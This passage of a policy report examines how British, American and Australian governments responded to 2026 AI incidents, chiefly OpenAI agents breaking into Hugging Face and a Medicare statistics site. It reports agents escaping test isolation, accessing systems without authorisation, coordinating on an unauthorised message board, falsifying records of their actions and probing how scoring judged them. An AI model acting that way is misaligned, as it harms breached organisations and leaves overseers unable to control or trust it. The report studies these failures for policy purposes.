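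Jarvis also disclosed that the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology had its own AI risk register, which did include loss-of-control scenarios. On a literal reading of the three-step scale, Britain had already assessed the threat. But Jarvis gave no likelihood or impact for these scenarios and did not say that anyone had to plan for them. He also did not explain why scenarios in the department's register were unsuitable for the national one.

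Another question tabled that day was about the mechanisms for coordinating preparedness for loss of control across government. Kanishka Narayan, then a junior technology minister, answered on 5 March that many experts took the possibility seriously (Narayan 2026, *Artificial Intelligence*). He described the AI Security Institute's research into whether models could evade human control and whether they tended to misbehave, and mentioned a funding consortium that would distribute up to £27 million for work on making AI systems follow people's goals. None of this work coordinates departments in an emergency. The simplest explanation for the omission is that no such mechanism existed, although ministers often answer awkward questions by describing whatever work they do have.

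### What the edition of 14 July contains

The 2026 register has 87 standalone risks and eight linked scenarios. The government's guide to it identifies seven additions and gives some reason for each.

| Addition | Reason the government gave |
|---|---|
| Digital resilience failure | The global IT outage of July 2024 |
| Cyber attack on water infrastructure | Reported cyber attacks on the water sector |
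| Cyber attack on data infrastructure | Reliance on vulnerable technology |
| Disruption to data infrastructure | Reliance on vulnerable technology |
| Interference in democracy | A new and emerging threat |
| Disruption to the criminal justice system | Strain on essential services |
| Accidental damage to the gas transmission network | Strain on essential services |

The Cabinet Office's *Risk of democratic interference added to National Risk Register* also reports seven new risks but includes a cyber attack on police systems, which the guide does not list. The guide may cover the police scenario under disruption to the criminal justice system, or one of the lists may be incomplete.

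In the water scenario, an attacker gets into a water company's control systems and installs destructive malware that leaves the company unable to see or operate its equipment. Recovery could take several months. In the data scenario, a sophisticated attack on one or more data centres lets the attacker steal customer information and trade secrets. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Government Updates UK's National Risk Register with Cyber Warnings*, the register gives these two scenarios and the police scenario a likelihood of 5 to 25 per cent and a "moderate" impact. For the data scenario, moderate means up to 200 deaths, up to 400 other casualties and costs of hundreds of millions of pounds.

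The guide describes AI as worsening existing dangers, for example by automating cyber attacks and lowering the skill they require. It also lists AI among the chronic risks, and every department that owns a risk must provide evidence of how chronic risks interact with the emergency it is responsible for. The department that owns the water scenario, for instance, would have to consider how AI might help an attacker. Willis and colleagues treated AI in much the same way in the American assessment.

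The guide does not mention loss of control. The new digital scenarios start with a malicious attacker or a technical failure. Jones, by then Chief Secretary to the Prime Minister, who presented the register to Parliament, described the danger as criminals using AI for cyber attacks. The Cabinet Office's progress report on resilience, published the same day, has one paragraph on AI, which covers the economy, jobs, cyber attacks and deepfakes.

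The classified assessment may still have included a loss-of-control scenario, because the guide acknowledges that the public register omits some highly sensitive subjects. But the government's announcements that October would be hard to understand if emergency planners had already assigned the problem to a department.

### From near misses to a plan in progress

Hugging Face disclosed the break-in by AI agents on 16 July, two days after the register came out. In August the NCSC responded to this and similar incidents in a statement by its chief technology officer, Ollie Whitehouse. He said that AI models had carried out unsanctioned actions and sometimes deceived people on the open internet. He added that developers and users needed strong safeguards, real-time oversight and "clear plans for responding when the unexpected happens", but he did not mention a government plan.

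On 12 October, Narayan (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Policy*, told Parliament that the government was "developing our plans for how government should respond when AI agents cause serious harm". By then he was Minister for AI, attending cabinet and based in the Cabinet Office, which produces the register. The Cabinet Office would work on the plans with the NCSC, the AI Security Institute and the Department for Digital, Culture, Media and Sport. In an incident, officials would have to find out quickly what had gone wrong, contain it and help the people affected.

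The Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026) explains that this is a separate problem because an incident involving AI agents could move faster and spread more widely than the emergencies governments are designed to handle. It defines loss-of-control risk as autonomous systems evading human oversight. This is a much clearer official acknowledgement of the threat than anything in the July guide.

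The October plan is the closest Britain has come to the last step of the scale, but it was unfinished. Narayan named the bodies involved without saying which would take charge in an incident. He had more to report on cyber defence, where two pilot programmes had used AI to find and address 1,352 vulnerabilities across 18 departments. He also announced that the AI Security Institute was testing the newest models. According to LBC's *AI breach of UK cyber defences 'likely, if not inevitable', minister warns*, this followed the reversal of a White House ban on British access to the latest American models. A British plan would depend heavily on such access, because the developer and its logs would probably be in another country.

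Narayan also said that the government was considering changes to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, then in the House of Lords, so that organisations would identify and report near misses. Nuala Polo of the Ada Lovelace Institute, which studies the social effects of AI, criticised the package for having no new regulatory power, no timetable and no obligation on developers. She warned in ITPro's *UK's AI minister promises greater safeguards* that even the reporting duty might fall only on the victims (hospitals, utilities and other essential services). That would be a serious weakness because a hospital might not know that the intruder in its network was an AI agent.

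The government could test its plan in Operation Albiston Shadow. The home defence exercise, planned for 2027, will involve ministers and hundreds of officials and simulate cyber attacks and other national security threats, according to IBTimes UK's *UK Warns AI Could Target Water Supplies and Police Systems*. The Cabinet Office is also updating its classified emergency plans, the "War Books", for the first time since 2004. It is unclear whether either project covers an AI system that nobody directs.

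### The attack on the Department for Work and Pensions

In late November a cyber attack hit the Department for Work and Pensions, which pays pensions and benefits. The department shut down online services as a precaution, some for more than 48 hours. It brought in 600 extra staff for its helplines, according to LBC's *Cyber attack on DWP was 'AI-enabled', says Burnham*. Regular payments continued, and the government had found no evidence that the attackers had taken personal data.

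Prime Minister Andy Burnham discussed the attack on 30 November before the Liaison Committee, which is made up of the MPs who chair Parliament's other committees. He said that its speed and nature indicated that the attackers had used AI tools, and that officials had prepared for this scenario and followed a "well-rehearsed plan". The government could say this because cyber attacks had been on its preparedness agenda for years, whereas it had started writing a plan for an AI agent acting on its own only weeks earlier.

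The attack fits Birkland's definition fairly well. It was sudden, it affected an identifiable group of claimants, and officials and the public learned of it no more than days apart. It meets the rarity criterion less well, since Burnham told the MPs that the NCSC had received more reports of AI-assisted attacks in November than in the previous six months combined. Nobody suggested that an AI system had chosen the target, so the attack was not evidence of loss of control.

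Burnham used the occasion to talk about loss of control anyway. He read from a letter the AI Security Institute had sent him the day before. The institute believed, though it remained "highly uncertain", that AI capabilities could advance faster than people's ability to oversee and control them. LBC's *Burnham warns AI could cause 'significant harm' without new rules* also reports that he was creating a cabinet committee on AI. Jones had asked for something similar in 2023.

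Most of Burnham's proposals were international. He wanted the G20, which Britain would chair in 2027, to agree a "Manchester Compact" on AI. Its four principles were that people should be able to step in when AI goes wrong, developers should disclose risks and report incidents quickly, independent experts should check how developers manage those risks, and the technology should stay out of the hands of bad actors. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promptly endorsed the effort, according to Vanguard's *World at AI 'tipping point', UK PM warns* (2026).

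Faster incident reports would help emergency planners, but the compact is mainly about preventing accidents. At home, Burnham ordered an expert-led review of the attack to make the department and the rest of government more resilient. ITPro's *AI could soon operate without human control, Burnham warns* reports that, at the start of December, ministers were also preparing to publish a National Cyber Action Plan the following week. Although the prime minister spoke about AI escaping human control, a review and a cyber security action plan are normal responses to an attack of this kind.

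### Procedure or the lack of an event

The register may omit loss of control because its procedure could not accommodate the risk. A department would have had to describe a plausible emergency, choose a likelihood for the next few years and defend it to a panel of experts who disagree about whether the danger is real. The rules also leave the time period unclear. Officials assess malicious threats over two years because those threats change quickly. They would presumably use five years for an AI system acting without human direction, since it is not a malicious person, but the reason for the shorter period applies at least as well to AI.

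The government has scored other risks that are hardly easier to assess than AI loss of control. The register includes a nuclear miscalculation between other countries, although estimates of the chance of nuclear war vary enormously. Officials also scored disease X without knowing what the disease would be. The scale has a grade for risks below 0.2 per cent, so a low probability does not prevent a risk from being scored. The technology department had already written loss-of-control scenarios, although these may not have been detailed enough to score.

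The procedure is therefore an obstacle mainly because someone has to start it. While the government classed AI as a chronic risk, it could point to that classification when asked about loss of control, and no department had to produce a scenario.

The other explanation is that nothing had happened. The guide links digital resilience failure to the 2024 outage and the water scenario to reported attacks, and uses the 2025 blackout in Spain and Portugal to revise the power-cut scenario. After the summer's AI incidents, the government went from recommending plans to writing one in less than three months. Narayan cited an Australian case, in which an OpenAI agent had broken into a government website, as a reason for concern. None of the AI incidents was a disaster, so near misses seem to have been enough to start the planning.

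Not every addition needed an event. The guide cites none for interference in democracy or damage to the gas network. Politics also changed between March and October, when Narayan rose from junior minister to the cabinet. Burnham told the Liaison Committee that he had needed persuading to create the post and was now "extremely relieved" that he had. An AI minister in the cabinet might have pressed for a plan even without the incidents, though they must have made the case much easier to make.

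The two explanations overlap, because an event makes the procedure easier to follow. After the 2024 outage, officials could estimate how many systems would fail, for how long and at what cost. Influenza and the Cold War's false alarms give them a similar basis for estimates about disease X and nuclear miscalculation. For loss of control, officials had only hypothetical cases and laboratory tests until the summer of 2026.

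Hugging Face disclosed the break-in two days after the register's publication, so the omission cannot mean that officials considered the incident and dismissed it. Even an AI incident in May or June 2026 would probably have come too late for inclusion, since the 2024 outage did not lead to a new entry until two years later, after the 2025 edition. Officials can add recent events faster when they already have a suitable category. For example, the guide mentions the 2026 terrorist attack in Golders Green as an instance of an existing risk.

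The next edition will be a better test, since officials will have had time to turn the incidents of 2026 into a scenario. If it still omits loss of control, the lack of an event will no longer be a good explanation. The government may finish its plan for AI agents before then. Loss of control would then count as "planned for" in Britain without ever having had a published score.

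## The Hugging Face intrusion of July 2026 and the response in Washington

The British government started writing a plan for AI agents within three months of the break-in at Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. Washington was in a better position to act, because OpenAI, whose agents carried out the break-in, is subject to American law. In the five months after the break-in, a senator opened an inquiry, the president signed an agreement with AI companies, and officials set up two task forces. These efforts changed what the government asked of the companies, but by early December 2026 there was no sign of a federal plan for an AI system that its developer could not control.

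### What happened and when people found out

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well several of its models could attack computer systems. It had reduced their safeguards for the tests and tried to isolate them from the internet. The models got around the isolation and gained unauthorised access to parts of OpenAI's research infrastructure and to Hugging Face's systems. Most of the activity came from an internal research model comparable in scale to GPT-5.6 Sol, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026).

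OpenAI asked METR, which measures what AI systems can do, and Redwood Research, which studies AI safety, to examine the agents' behaviour. Three researchers from the two organisations spent six days at the company. According to MeriTalk's *Hawley Opens OpenAI Probe Over Hugging Face Security Incident*, the researchers found that more than 1,200 agents that were supposed to work independently had begun communicating through an unauthorised message board. The agents exchanged over 70,000 messages and files there, and about 700 of them joined the attack. Roughly 7 per cent of the transcripts that METR evaluated contained falsified records of an agent's actions, though METR described the falsification as small in scale.

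In late July, Fortune (2026) reported that the agents had been looking in Hugging Face's data for answers to the test, but the August analysis concluded that they were mainly trying to work out how the scoring system judged them. Neither account involves malice, and Adrien Carreira, who worked on Hugging Face's own investigation, thought the agent had been finding out what it could do and "wasn't trying to break things".

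Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on 16 July. OpenAI (2026) announced on 21 July that its own models were responsible, and first described the message board at a security conference on 5 August. On 26 August it published a 37-page technical report, and METR and Redwood released a 91-page analysis the same day, according to Fortune (2026). The public learned how many agents had taken part almost six weeks after Hugging Face's disclosure.

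The outside analysis was also narrow. OpenAI asked the researchers to look only at 7 to 13 July, although agents had been using unauthorised message boards since May and the compromise of OpenAI's infrastructure continued after 13 July. METR took no payment from OpenAI for the work, but it did not review how the company conducted its own investigation or establish when the company first knew about the behaviour.

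### How well the break-in fits Birkland's definition

The break-in clearly meets the condition about harm because it showed that hundreds of agents could cooperate against a real company when nobody had told them to. The known damage was limited. OpenAI found that the models had also used accounts on four other services, but it found no evidence of wider effects. The incident was therefore a near miss, and it is much better documented than the hypothetical one at the beginning.

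The attack seemed sudden to the public, which learned of it in mid-July, just after it happened. Inside OpenAI, the behaviour behind it had been developing for more than two months, according to CyberScoop's *OpenAI*. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company missed, or did not act on, several signs that its models were breaking out of their test environments. In the months before July, OpenAI therefore had a rising indicator that it could have acted on before any outsider was hurt.

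In July the event was rare, as nobody had publicly described an attack by so many cooperating agents before. But on 30 July Anthropic disclosed that its models had breached three organisations during misconfigured tests, and by October the public had learned of more cases, including an OpenAI agent's entry into an Australian government website. These cases made the event less rare, which weakens its fit with Birkland's definition, but they may have helped the issue politically if O'Donovan is right that policy windows open through accumulated experience.

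Hugging Face and its users are a definable community of interest, so the harm was concentrated enough for a focusing event. But they are unlikely to act as a pressure group. OpenAI presented its first disclosure as a joint effort with Hugging Face, and the site's users do not share a representative in Congress as the fishing towns of Prince William Sound did.

Policymakers and the public seem to have learned of the event at about the same time, from the two companies' announcements in July, although it is unclear whether OpenAI privately told any federal agency first. Knowledge of what had happened spread much less evenly. OpenAI held the evidence and chose when to publish its reports and which period outsiders could examine.

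The Hugging Face break-in fits the definition of a focusing event better than most AI incidents probably will. It lacked the long public uncertainty of Three Mile Island because the attack was over by the time Americans heard about it.

### Washington from August to December

The first response came from the White House, which in early August was working with AI companies on safety measures that neither side made public, according to *As AI models break free, White House works with firms* (Tucker, 2026). Lawmakers complained that the strategy was "ad-hoc", while the companies offered ideas they hoped would let them keep their federal contracts.

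By the middle of that month, employees of AI companies had published an open letter asking governments to "pace" the development of the most advanced AI. Their main concern was that AI systems might soon do AI research with little human help. That concern is related to the break-in but would have existed without it. In *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, Fist, Khan and colleagues accepted part of the argument. They were unsure whether slowing down would do more good than harm, so they looked for measures worth taking either way. Their proposals included giving the government more information about automated research and improving its ability to respond.

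Congress took up the incident formally only after the August reports. On 9 September Josh Hawley, a Republican senator from Missouri, sent OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, a six-page letter with 16 questions and a deadline of 1 October. He wrote that "new, disturbing evidence" had prompted the inquiry, according to Reuters' *OpenAI faces Senate probe into Hugging Face incident*, and called OpenAI's decision to continue the tests "reckless". Much of this evidence came from the METR and Redwood analysis. The break-in had already been public for eight weeks, so Hawley's case rested on the later analysis, with its numbers and its account of cooperation among the agents.

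Hawley chairs the Senate subcommittee on disaster management. AI had usually come before committees that deal with technology, commerce or the courts. Hawley asked about systems that act on their own, but his questions concerned what OpenAI had known and done. It is unclear whether he asked FEMA how it would respond to a worse case.

Other lawmakers responded the same week. Chris Van Hollen, a Maryland Democrat, asked OpenAI to give federal cybersecurity agencies the information they needed to assess its models. Bernie Sanders, an independent senator, announced a bill to ban "superintelligent AI" and pause advanced development until a federal regulator had written safety rules. Associated Press' *Senators from both parties question OpenAI on Hugging Face breach* (2026) links this activity to both the break-in and the resignation that week of Jacob Coxon, an Anthropic researcher who accused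 his employer and OpenAI of caring more about beating competitors than about safety.

Company leaders then argued publicly for going slower. On 12 September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay on pacing AI development, and Altman said he agreed. On 23 September both briefed the UN Security Council on the risks of AI.

President Trump, by contrast, had promised not to hold the industry back in a September post announcing an "AI Force". He said that the criminal and civil courts could deal with anything bad it did, according to The Insider's *Дональд Трамп объявил о создании «Сил искусственного интеллекта»*. He blamed opposition to AI on the "radical left", whom he accused of inventing hoaxes.

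On 29 September Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, his preferred term for AI, with the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX. The one-page text is voluntary. According to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026), a law firm's summary, each company agreed to:

- monitor its models during training and use, and prevent them from hacking or gaining unintended access to other systems
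- give an internal team the job of checking that these controls work
- hire an external auditor
- have an independent committee of its board oversee the arrangement

At the signing, the vice president praised the administration's preference for working with AI companies over regulating them (Robles, 2026, *White House unveils 'super intelligence' executive order and industry accord*). Trump described the accord as "morally binding".

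The next day an official at the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces competition and consumer law, confirmed an investigation of Anthropic, OpenAI and other AI companies. According to press reports, the investigation began before OpenAI disclosed its part in the break-in. If so, the incident may have widened or accelerated the investigation but cannot have caused it.

Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force on 4 October. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, leads it with FTC chairman Andrew Ferguson, Pentagon chief technology officer Emil Michael and Scott Kupor, who heads the federal personnel office. They report to the president and his chief of staff, according to the Associated Press's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026). The announcement emphasised keeping America ahead in AI.

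At its meeting on 15 October, the Force adopted its charter and commissioned a report from the President's Council of Advisers on Science and Technology. Gold (2026), in *White House’s AI task force gets to work*, lists the report's subjects as cybersecurity and critical infrastructure, biosecurity and dual-use applications, and "model control and accountability". Michael will build a system for laboratories to give the government early warning of breaches, hacks and similar problems. Stan (2026), in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*, quotes the Force's leaders warning that they would not tolerate "delayed notification". The Force has 120 days to recommend how the government should handle AI, a period that ends on 1 February 2027 if counted from the president's announcement, or on 12 February if counted from the charter.

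The Force's first case concerned Anthropic's agents, not the Hugging Face break-in. The agents had submitted 20 incomplete visa applications through the State Department's website during tests between May and August. Clayton cited the case as a reason to consider making incident reports mandatory, according to MeriTalk's *AI Czar Calls New Task Force the ‘Cop on the Beat’* (2026).

The Justice Department announced its own Super Intelligence Task Force on 5 November, under a memorandum dated 13 October. National Law Review describes the task force's purpose as protecting against "misuse" of AI by foreign states, criminal organisations, and people or companies engaged in fraud or other unlawful conduct. It will coordinate investigations, recommend priorities for prosecutors and serve as the department's contact with Clayton's group.

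On 3 December members of the Force met the six companies that had signed the accord. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) gives the dates they set. The companies would form internal teams and hire auditors by 31 December 2026. They would have minimum standards for their controls in place by 31 January 2027, and aim to hold the first board committee meetings by then. The controls would help to ensure that models "do not access digital or technical systems in unexpected ways". Such unexpected access is a fair description of what happened in July.

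| Date in 2026 | Step | What it mainly concerned | Position on the scale for loss of control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early August | Private White House work with companies | Systems acting on their own | Discussed |
| By mid-August | Open letter from AI company employees | Automated AI research | None, since officials did not write it |
| 9 September | Hawley's inquiry | Systems acting on their own, and OpenAI's decisions | Discussed |
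| 23 September | Briefing of the UN Security Council | AI risks in general | Discussed |
| 29 September | White House accord | Both misuse and systems acting on their own | Discussed; companies do the assessing |
| 30 September | FTC investigation confirmed | The companies' conduct | Discussed at most |
| 15 October | Risk report commissioned | Both | Discussed; the report could raise it to "assessed" |
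| 15 October | Work begins on an early-warning system | Both | Discussed; the system could form part of a plan |
| 5 November | Justice Department task force | Misuse by people | None |
| 3 December | Dates set for the accord | Mainly systems acting on their own | Discussed |

Several of these steps concerned systems acting on their own, whereas the American and British reactions to Claude Mythos Preview in April focused on criminals. In that respect, the break-in changed how officials defined the problem. But it did not move the threat past the first step of the scale, because companies would do most of the work the government requested.

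### Bills, defence provisions and emergency plans

Some lawmakers wanted a legal duty to contain AI systems. In August, because of the break-in, Democratic congressman Suhas Subramanyam asked for containment language in the FRONTIER Act, a House bill on the safety of the most advanced models. He also wanted a committee to begin amending the bill in September, according to *Lawmaker pushes for AI containment language in FRONTIER Act* (Kelley, 2026). On 19 November, Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat and one of the bill's sponsors, published a revised outline that would set minimum federal safeguards and generally let states enforce laws at least as protective. Any containment rule would therefore bind developers without changing emergency agencies' plans.

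The annual defence bill offered another route, because Congress had used it to pass the Global Catastrophic Risk Management Act. The previous year's compromise version included a Pentagon committee to study artificial general intelligence, according to DefenseScoop's *NDAA would mandate new DOD steering committee on artificial general intelligence* (2025). But the bill for fiscal year 2027 had taken shape before the break-in, and its AI provisions mostly concerned weapons. Liang's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) describes a Senate text based on human judgement and responsibility. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning* describes a House text that would extend the Pentagon's policy on autonomous weapons to mission planning.

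Two amendments filed in June came closer to addressing loss of control. One listed risks from "varying levels of autonomy" in advanced AI, including weapons that choose targets without meaningful human control (House Rules Committee, 2026). The other would have the government study a secure national project to build artificial general intelligence, including its plans for contingencies and emergencies (House Rules Committee, 2026). It is unclear whether the House adopted either. The emergency planning in the second would cover only that hypothetical government project, not the private laboratories where the July incident happened.

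*Bipartisan Senate bill would push DOD to expand its oversight* (Vincent, 2026) reports that in October senators from both parties proposed new reporting requirements for the Pentagon's large AI contractors. These would help one department learn about problems with the commercial models it uses. By late November the argument over the defence bill was about exports of advanced chips to China, which had become more urgent after a scandal at the chipmaker Nvidia. *US Congress Eyes Defense Bill to Curb AI Chip Exports to China* (Kasanmascheff, 2026) describes support in both parties for putting export limits into the final text.

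There is no sign that by early December either FEMA or the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which helps protect civilian networks, had published a plan that names loss of control. Neither agency's head is among the four leaders of the Super Intelligence Force. Its members come from intelligence, defence, consumer protection and personnel management, and a Pentagon official will be responsible for the early-warning system. If a laboratory reported in February that it had lost control of a system, the government might learn of it sooner than in 2026, but it would still have to decide which department should act.

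### Competing explanations and their remedies

Officials in Washington chose remedies based on which explanation of the July attack they accepted, as Stone's work on causal stories suggests they would.

Security specialists could treat the intrusion as a cyber incident that OpenAI had handled badly. IANS's *OpenAI's Postmortem Recasts the Hugging Face Breach as an Incident Response Failure* (2026) points to gaps in monitoring and governance and to warning signs that the company missed. The familiar remedies include better logs, faster escalation and stricter separation between test systems and the internet. This explanation is accurate, and OpenAI might have prevented the attack if it had reacted to the signs in May or June. But it is incomplete because it treats the agents as if they were ordinary intruders. OpenAI itself concluded that the breach was as much a failure of alignment as of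 security, meaning that the models' behaviour departed from what their developers wanted.

Another explanation is that someone, perhaps an outside contractor, set up the tests incorrectly. This explanation was available because other incidents that summer looked like setup mistakes. Anthropic blamed misconfigured evaluations for the breaches it disclosed on 30 July. Dubach's *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* reports that OpenAI also described incidents involving AISI and Irregular, a company that tests AI security, as separate from the Hugging Face attack. If misconfiguration is the cause, the remedy is to check the test environment and the contract. But misconfiguration explains the Hugging Face attack poorly, because the agents circumvented controls that OpenAI had deliberately put in place. People who hear about several incidents at once may still attribute them all to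 the same cause.

People who saw the attack as a case of agents going rogue proposed more. According to The Decoder, METR wanted independent investigations of agent misbehaviour, with access to the models and their training. Investigators would ask whether the agents had deceived people or colluded, whether particular training runs had encouraged this, and whether the developer's remedy would address the cause. This might take weeks or months, so METR suggested shorter investigations to establish the basic facts sooner. These proposals are closer to air crash investigation than to emergency planning, but a government would need the findings to write a realistic plan.

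Clayton's explanation did not depend on resolving any of this. He rejected the idea that a system's autonomy excuses its maker, and said of products that hack websites, "If your product does that, you are responsible." In Stone's terms, he attributed the intrusion to an inadvertent cause, a company's carelessness. Hawley's criticism of OpenAI was similar, but he also called the agents rogue and was much more alarmed by them.

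Holding the developer responsible doesn't require agreement about what an AI system intends. It gives companies a reason to report early and help the people affected, and it leaves them little room to blame the model. But it isn't enough when the developer accepts responsibility and still can't stop the system. Similarly, oil companies were responsible for spills long before 1989, but the United States still needed a national plan for cleaning them up.

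The Justice Department's task force is based on another explanation, that people use AI to do harm. Its memorandum is about spies, criminals and fraud, and Attorney General Todd Blanche promised to keep the technology from being "manipulated by bad actors", according to Engadget's *DOJ just launched something called the Super Intelligence Task Force* (2026). Nobody had directed the July attack, but prosecutors might still have a case against a company whose agents broke into a computer system, since the memorandum covers unlawful conduct by companies. The department took up the part of the AI problem that fit its existing powers, much as cyber agencies had done after Mythos Preview.

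### The president, the midterms and Kingdon's three streams

By September 2026, two of the three things that Kingdon thinks must come together were in place: a recognised problem and a ready solution. Senators in both parties had named the problem, and the companies' leaders publicly agreed that it was serious. Proposals ranged from Sanders's ban to the modest list by Fist and colleagues, and included containment rules, independent investigations and mandatory reports.

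The government already had a solution in operation. According to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance*, a presidential order of 2 June allowed the National Security Agency to decide which models were advanced enough to need review and set up a way for developers to submit them voluntarily before release. But the main model in the July attack was an internal model that OpenAI did not intend to release, so the review would not have applied to it. The accord improved on the order by covering models during training.

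The politics were unfavourable to regulation because the president, who controlled the executive branch, rejected it. He argued that it would hinder the United States in its competition with China, according to NDTV's *Trump's AI Task Force To Commission Report On Technology's Risks*. The Force did not discuss new laws or rules at its first meeting. The measures the government adopted between August and December needed no vote in Congress and imposed no enforceable duty on companies. Proposals that needed a vote or would have imposed such a duty went no further.

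This supports Kingdon less than it seems to. Something did change while the politics were unfavourable, and a defender of the theory can always reply that voluntary measures were the solution that suited the politics. That reply is circular unless the defender says beforehand what the politics would permit. The response to ChatGPT makes this possible to some extent. It had produced institutes and declarations but no pause or licensing agency, and someone who knew that in July 2026 could have predicted an accord and a task force.

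Herweg and colleagues distinguish an agenda window from a decision window, which fits the autumn well. The agenda window was open by September, when officials were attaching solutions to the problem, but the decision window stayed closed.

In the midterm elections on 3 November, Democrats won at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate. More than half of voters in an NBC exit poll said that AI and data centres weighed heavily in their choice (Lau, Frame and colleagues, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, 2026). Crowell & Moring expects bills on subjects ranging from mandatory kill switches to a ban on superintelligence (*Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress*, 2026).

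Trump can still veto bills. Overriding a veto takes two-thirds of each chamber, which is 290 votes in the House and 67 in the Senate if everyone votes. Based on the November figures, the Democrats would need about 31 Republicans in the House and 11 in the Senate to do that, and four Republican senators just to end debate on most bills. Hawley's inquiry and the cross-party sponsorship of the FRONTIER Act show some Republican support, but probably not on that scale.

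It is also unclear what voters wanted. The exit poll combined AI with data centres, and voters passed more than 40 ballot measures to restrict data centres, which many people blame for higher electricity costs. The Senate voted 73 to 25 on 9 November to advance a bill that would, among other things, protect consumers from these costs. A data centre has a fixed location, neighbours and an effect on household bills, so it meets Birkland's condition about a definable community far better than a swarm of agents does. Members of Congress could respond to the election by acting on electricity prices and chip exports and still tell voters they had dealt with AI.

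Even the new majority disagreed about who should handle the subject. John Hickenlooper wanted a Senate select committee, while Van Hollen wanted a joint panel with the House. Lau and colleagues report that some incoming committee leaders resisted a new body to protect their own jurisdiction. In Baumgartner and Jones's terms, this was a fight over access to the institutions that decide an issue. A select committee might give loss of control a dedicated forum, which it lacks, while leaving the subject spread across existing committees would favour the parts of AI they already know.

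### Did the break-in change much?

One piece of evidence that the intrusion changed little is the state of the federal body best equipped to study such incidents. By November the Commerce Department's AI testing centre, the successor to the American AI Safety Institute, had no permanent leader and had stopped publishing its research, according to Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety* (2026). Its budget was $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's. Officials had asked its staff to report informally to the White House, which worried people who thought its findings might come to depend on politics. Others argued that being closer to the president could bring it more money and influence. The main evidence about the July attack came from OpenAI and two private organisations, whereas the Nuclear Regulatory Commission probably would not leave the study of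 a reactor accident to the operator and organisations it had invited.

Congress's record also supports a sceptical view. In 2024 a bipartisan Senate group recommended spending at least $32 billion over three years on AI development and safeguards, but little followed. A bill on children's internet safety has stalled repeatedly despite support in both parties. Trump does not share the fears of those who warn about losing control of AI, according to the Czech news site iDNES.cz (2026), which covered the December meeting.

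The accord relies on companies to police themselves. Vinh Nguyen, formerly the National Security Agency's chief AI officer, argues in the Council on Foreign Relations' *Five Ways to Make the New AI Task Force a Success* that self-regulation can be effective if the government and other affected groups take part. The nuclear industry's inspection body is a good precedent, but its members also answered to a regulator that could close their plants. No federal agency has comparable power over an AI laboratory. An auditor hired by an AI company and reporting to its board is in a weaker position than the nuclear inspectors were.

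Those who expect more point out that it is still early. One of the outside investigators, writing in a personal capacity on the blog Planned Obsolescence, called the attack "a major warning shot" and feared it might be the last. Even Three Mile Island and *Exxon Valdez* took up to a year and a half to produce their main reforms. On that timetable, the Hugging Face break-in could fairly be judged at the beginning of 2028.

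The companies have deadlines in December and January, the Force must make its recommendations in February, and incoming Democratic chairs have promised investigations with subpoenas, which are harder to ignore than a senator's letter. Clayton was already considering mandatory reports while Trump was rejecting regulation, so the administration may be less united than his speeches suggest.

For emergency preparedness, the sceptics have the better case so far. Nearly everything scheduled for the winter concerns how companies will monitor their own models or how soon they must report problems to the government. These measures are useful, and their absence made the July intrusion worse. But governments adopted two conventions within five months of the Chernobyl accident, while about as long after the July intrusion, the United States had not publicly named anyone to lead the response to an AI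 system that nobody controlled.

The report from the president's science advisers is the most likely route to the next step of the scale. Its third subject, "model control and accountability", could include loss of control, or it could become another review of companies' safeguards. If the advisers estimate how likely a loss of control is and how it would affect the country, their estimate would replace RAND's sceptical judgement of 2024, which predates the attack on Hugging Face.

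## The OpenAI agent in Australia's Medicare portal

American officials were responding to a break-in at a private company, but in Australia the victim was the government. An OpenAI agent entered one of its health websites in June 2026. The intrusion did little damage, but by November the government had promised a new regulator and compulsory incident reports. Much of the anger in Canberra was about how long OpenAI had taken to tell anyone.

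### Who knew, and when

Early on 19 June Australian time (18 June in the United States), the agent got into the Medicare Statistics Reporting Service, a site run by Services Australia, the agency responsible for the country's public health insurance. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the events from official emails and text messages. OpenAI had asked the agent, an internal model without the usual safeguards, to research medical spending. The agent failed to get non-public data from another health body, then turned to the Medicare site and retrieved both public and non-public data.

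OpenAI told Services Australia that the agent had read parts of internal program files and settings, obtained a list of files and saved a small test file on the server. ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’* adds that the non-public material included aggregate statistics. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had reached patient records. Accounts conflict on whether the agent accessed passwords and other credentials. OpenAI's email reported no evidence that it had, but Dinheiro Vivo's *OpenAI reconhece erros na resposta à infiltração no sistema de saúde australiano*, a Portuguese report on the company's later testimony, lists them among the things the agent consulted.

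The number of affected sites is also uncertain. TechRadar's *'This situation is obviously unacceptable'* names three other public bodies, one federal and two state, as possibly affected. Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* (2026) puts the total at five or more.

| Date in 2026 (Australian time) | Who learned of the intrusion | Days since it happened |
|---|---|---|
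| By 12 August | OpenAI's security team | 54 |
| 11 September | Services Australia's cyber security staff | 84 |
| 15 September | Australian Signals Directorate, the national cyber agency | 88 |
| 19 September | The prime minister's office and the National Cyber Security Coordinator | 92 |
| 24 September | The public | 97 |

OpenAI found the June intrusion after its agents attacked Hugging Face in July, while it was searching the records of billions of old test and training runs. Without that attack, Australia might never have heard about the intrusion. After finding it, the company took about another month to notify anyone, which it attributed to "validating and investigating the facts". Its email of 10 September went to an address for tips from the public that staff checked once a day.

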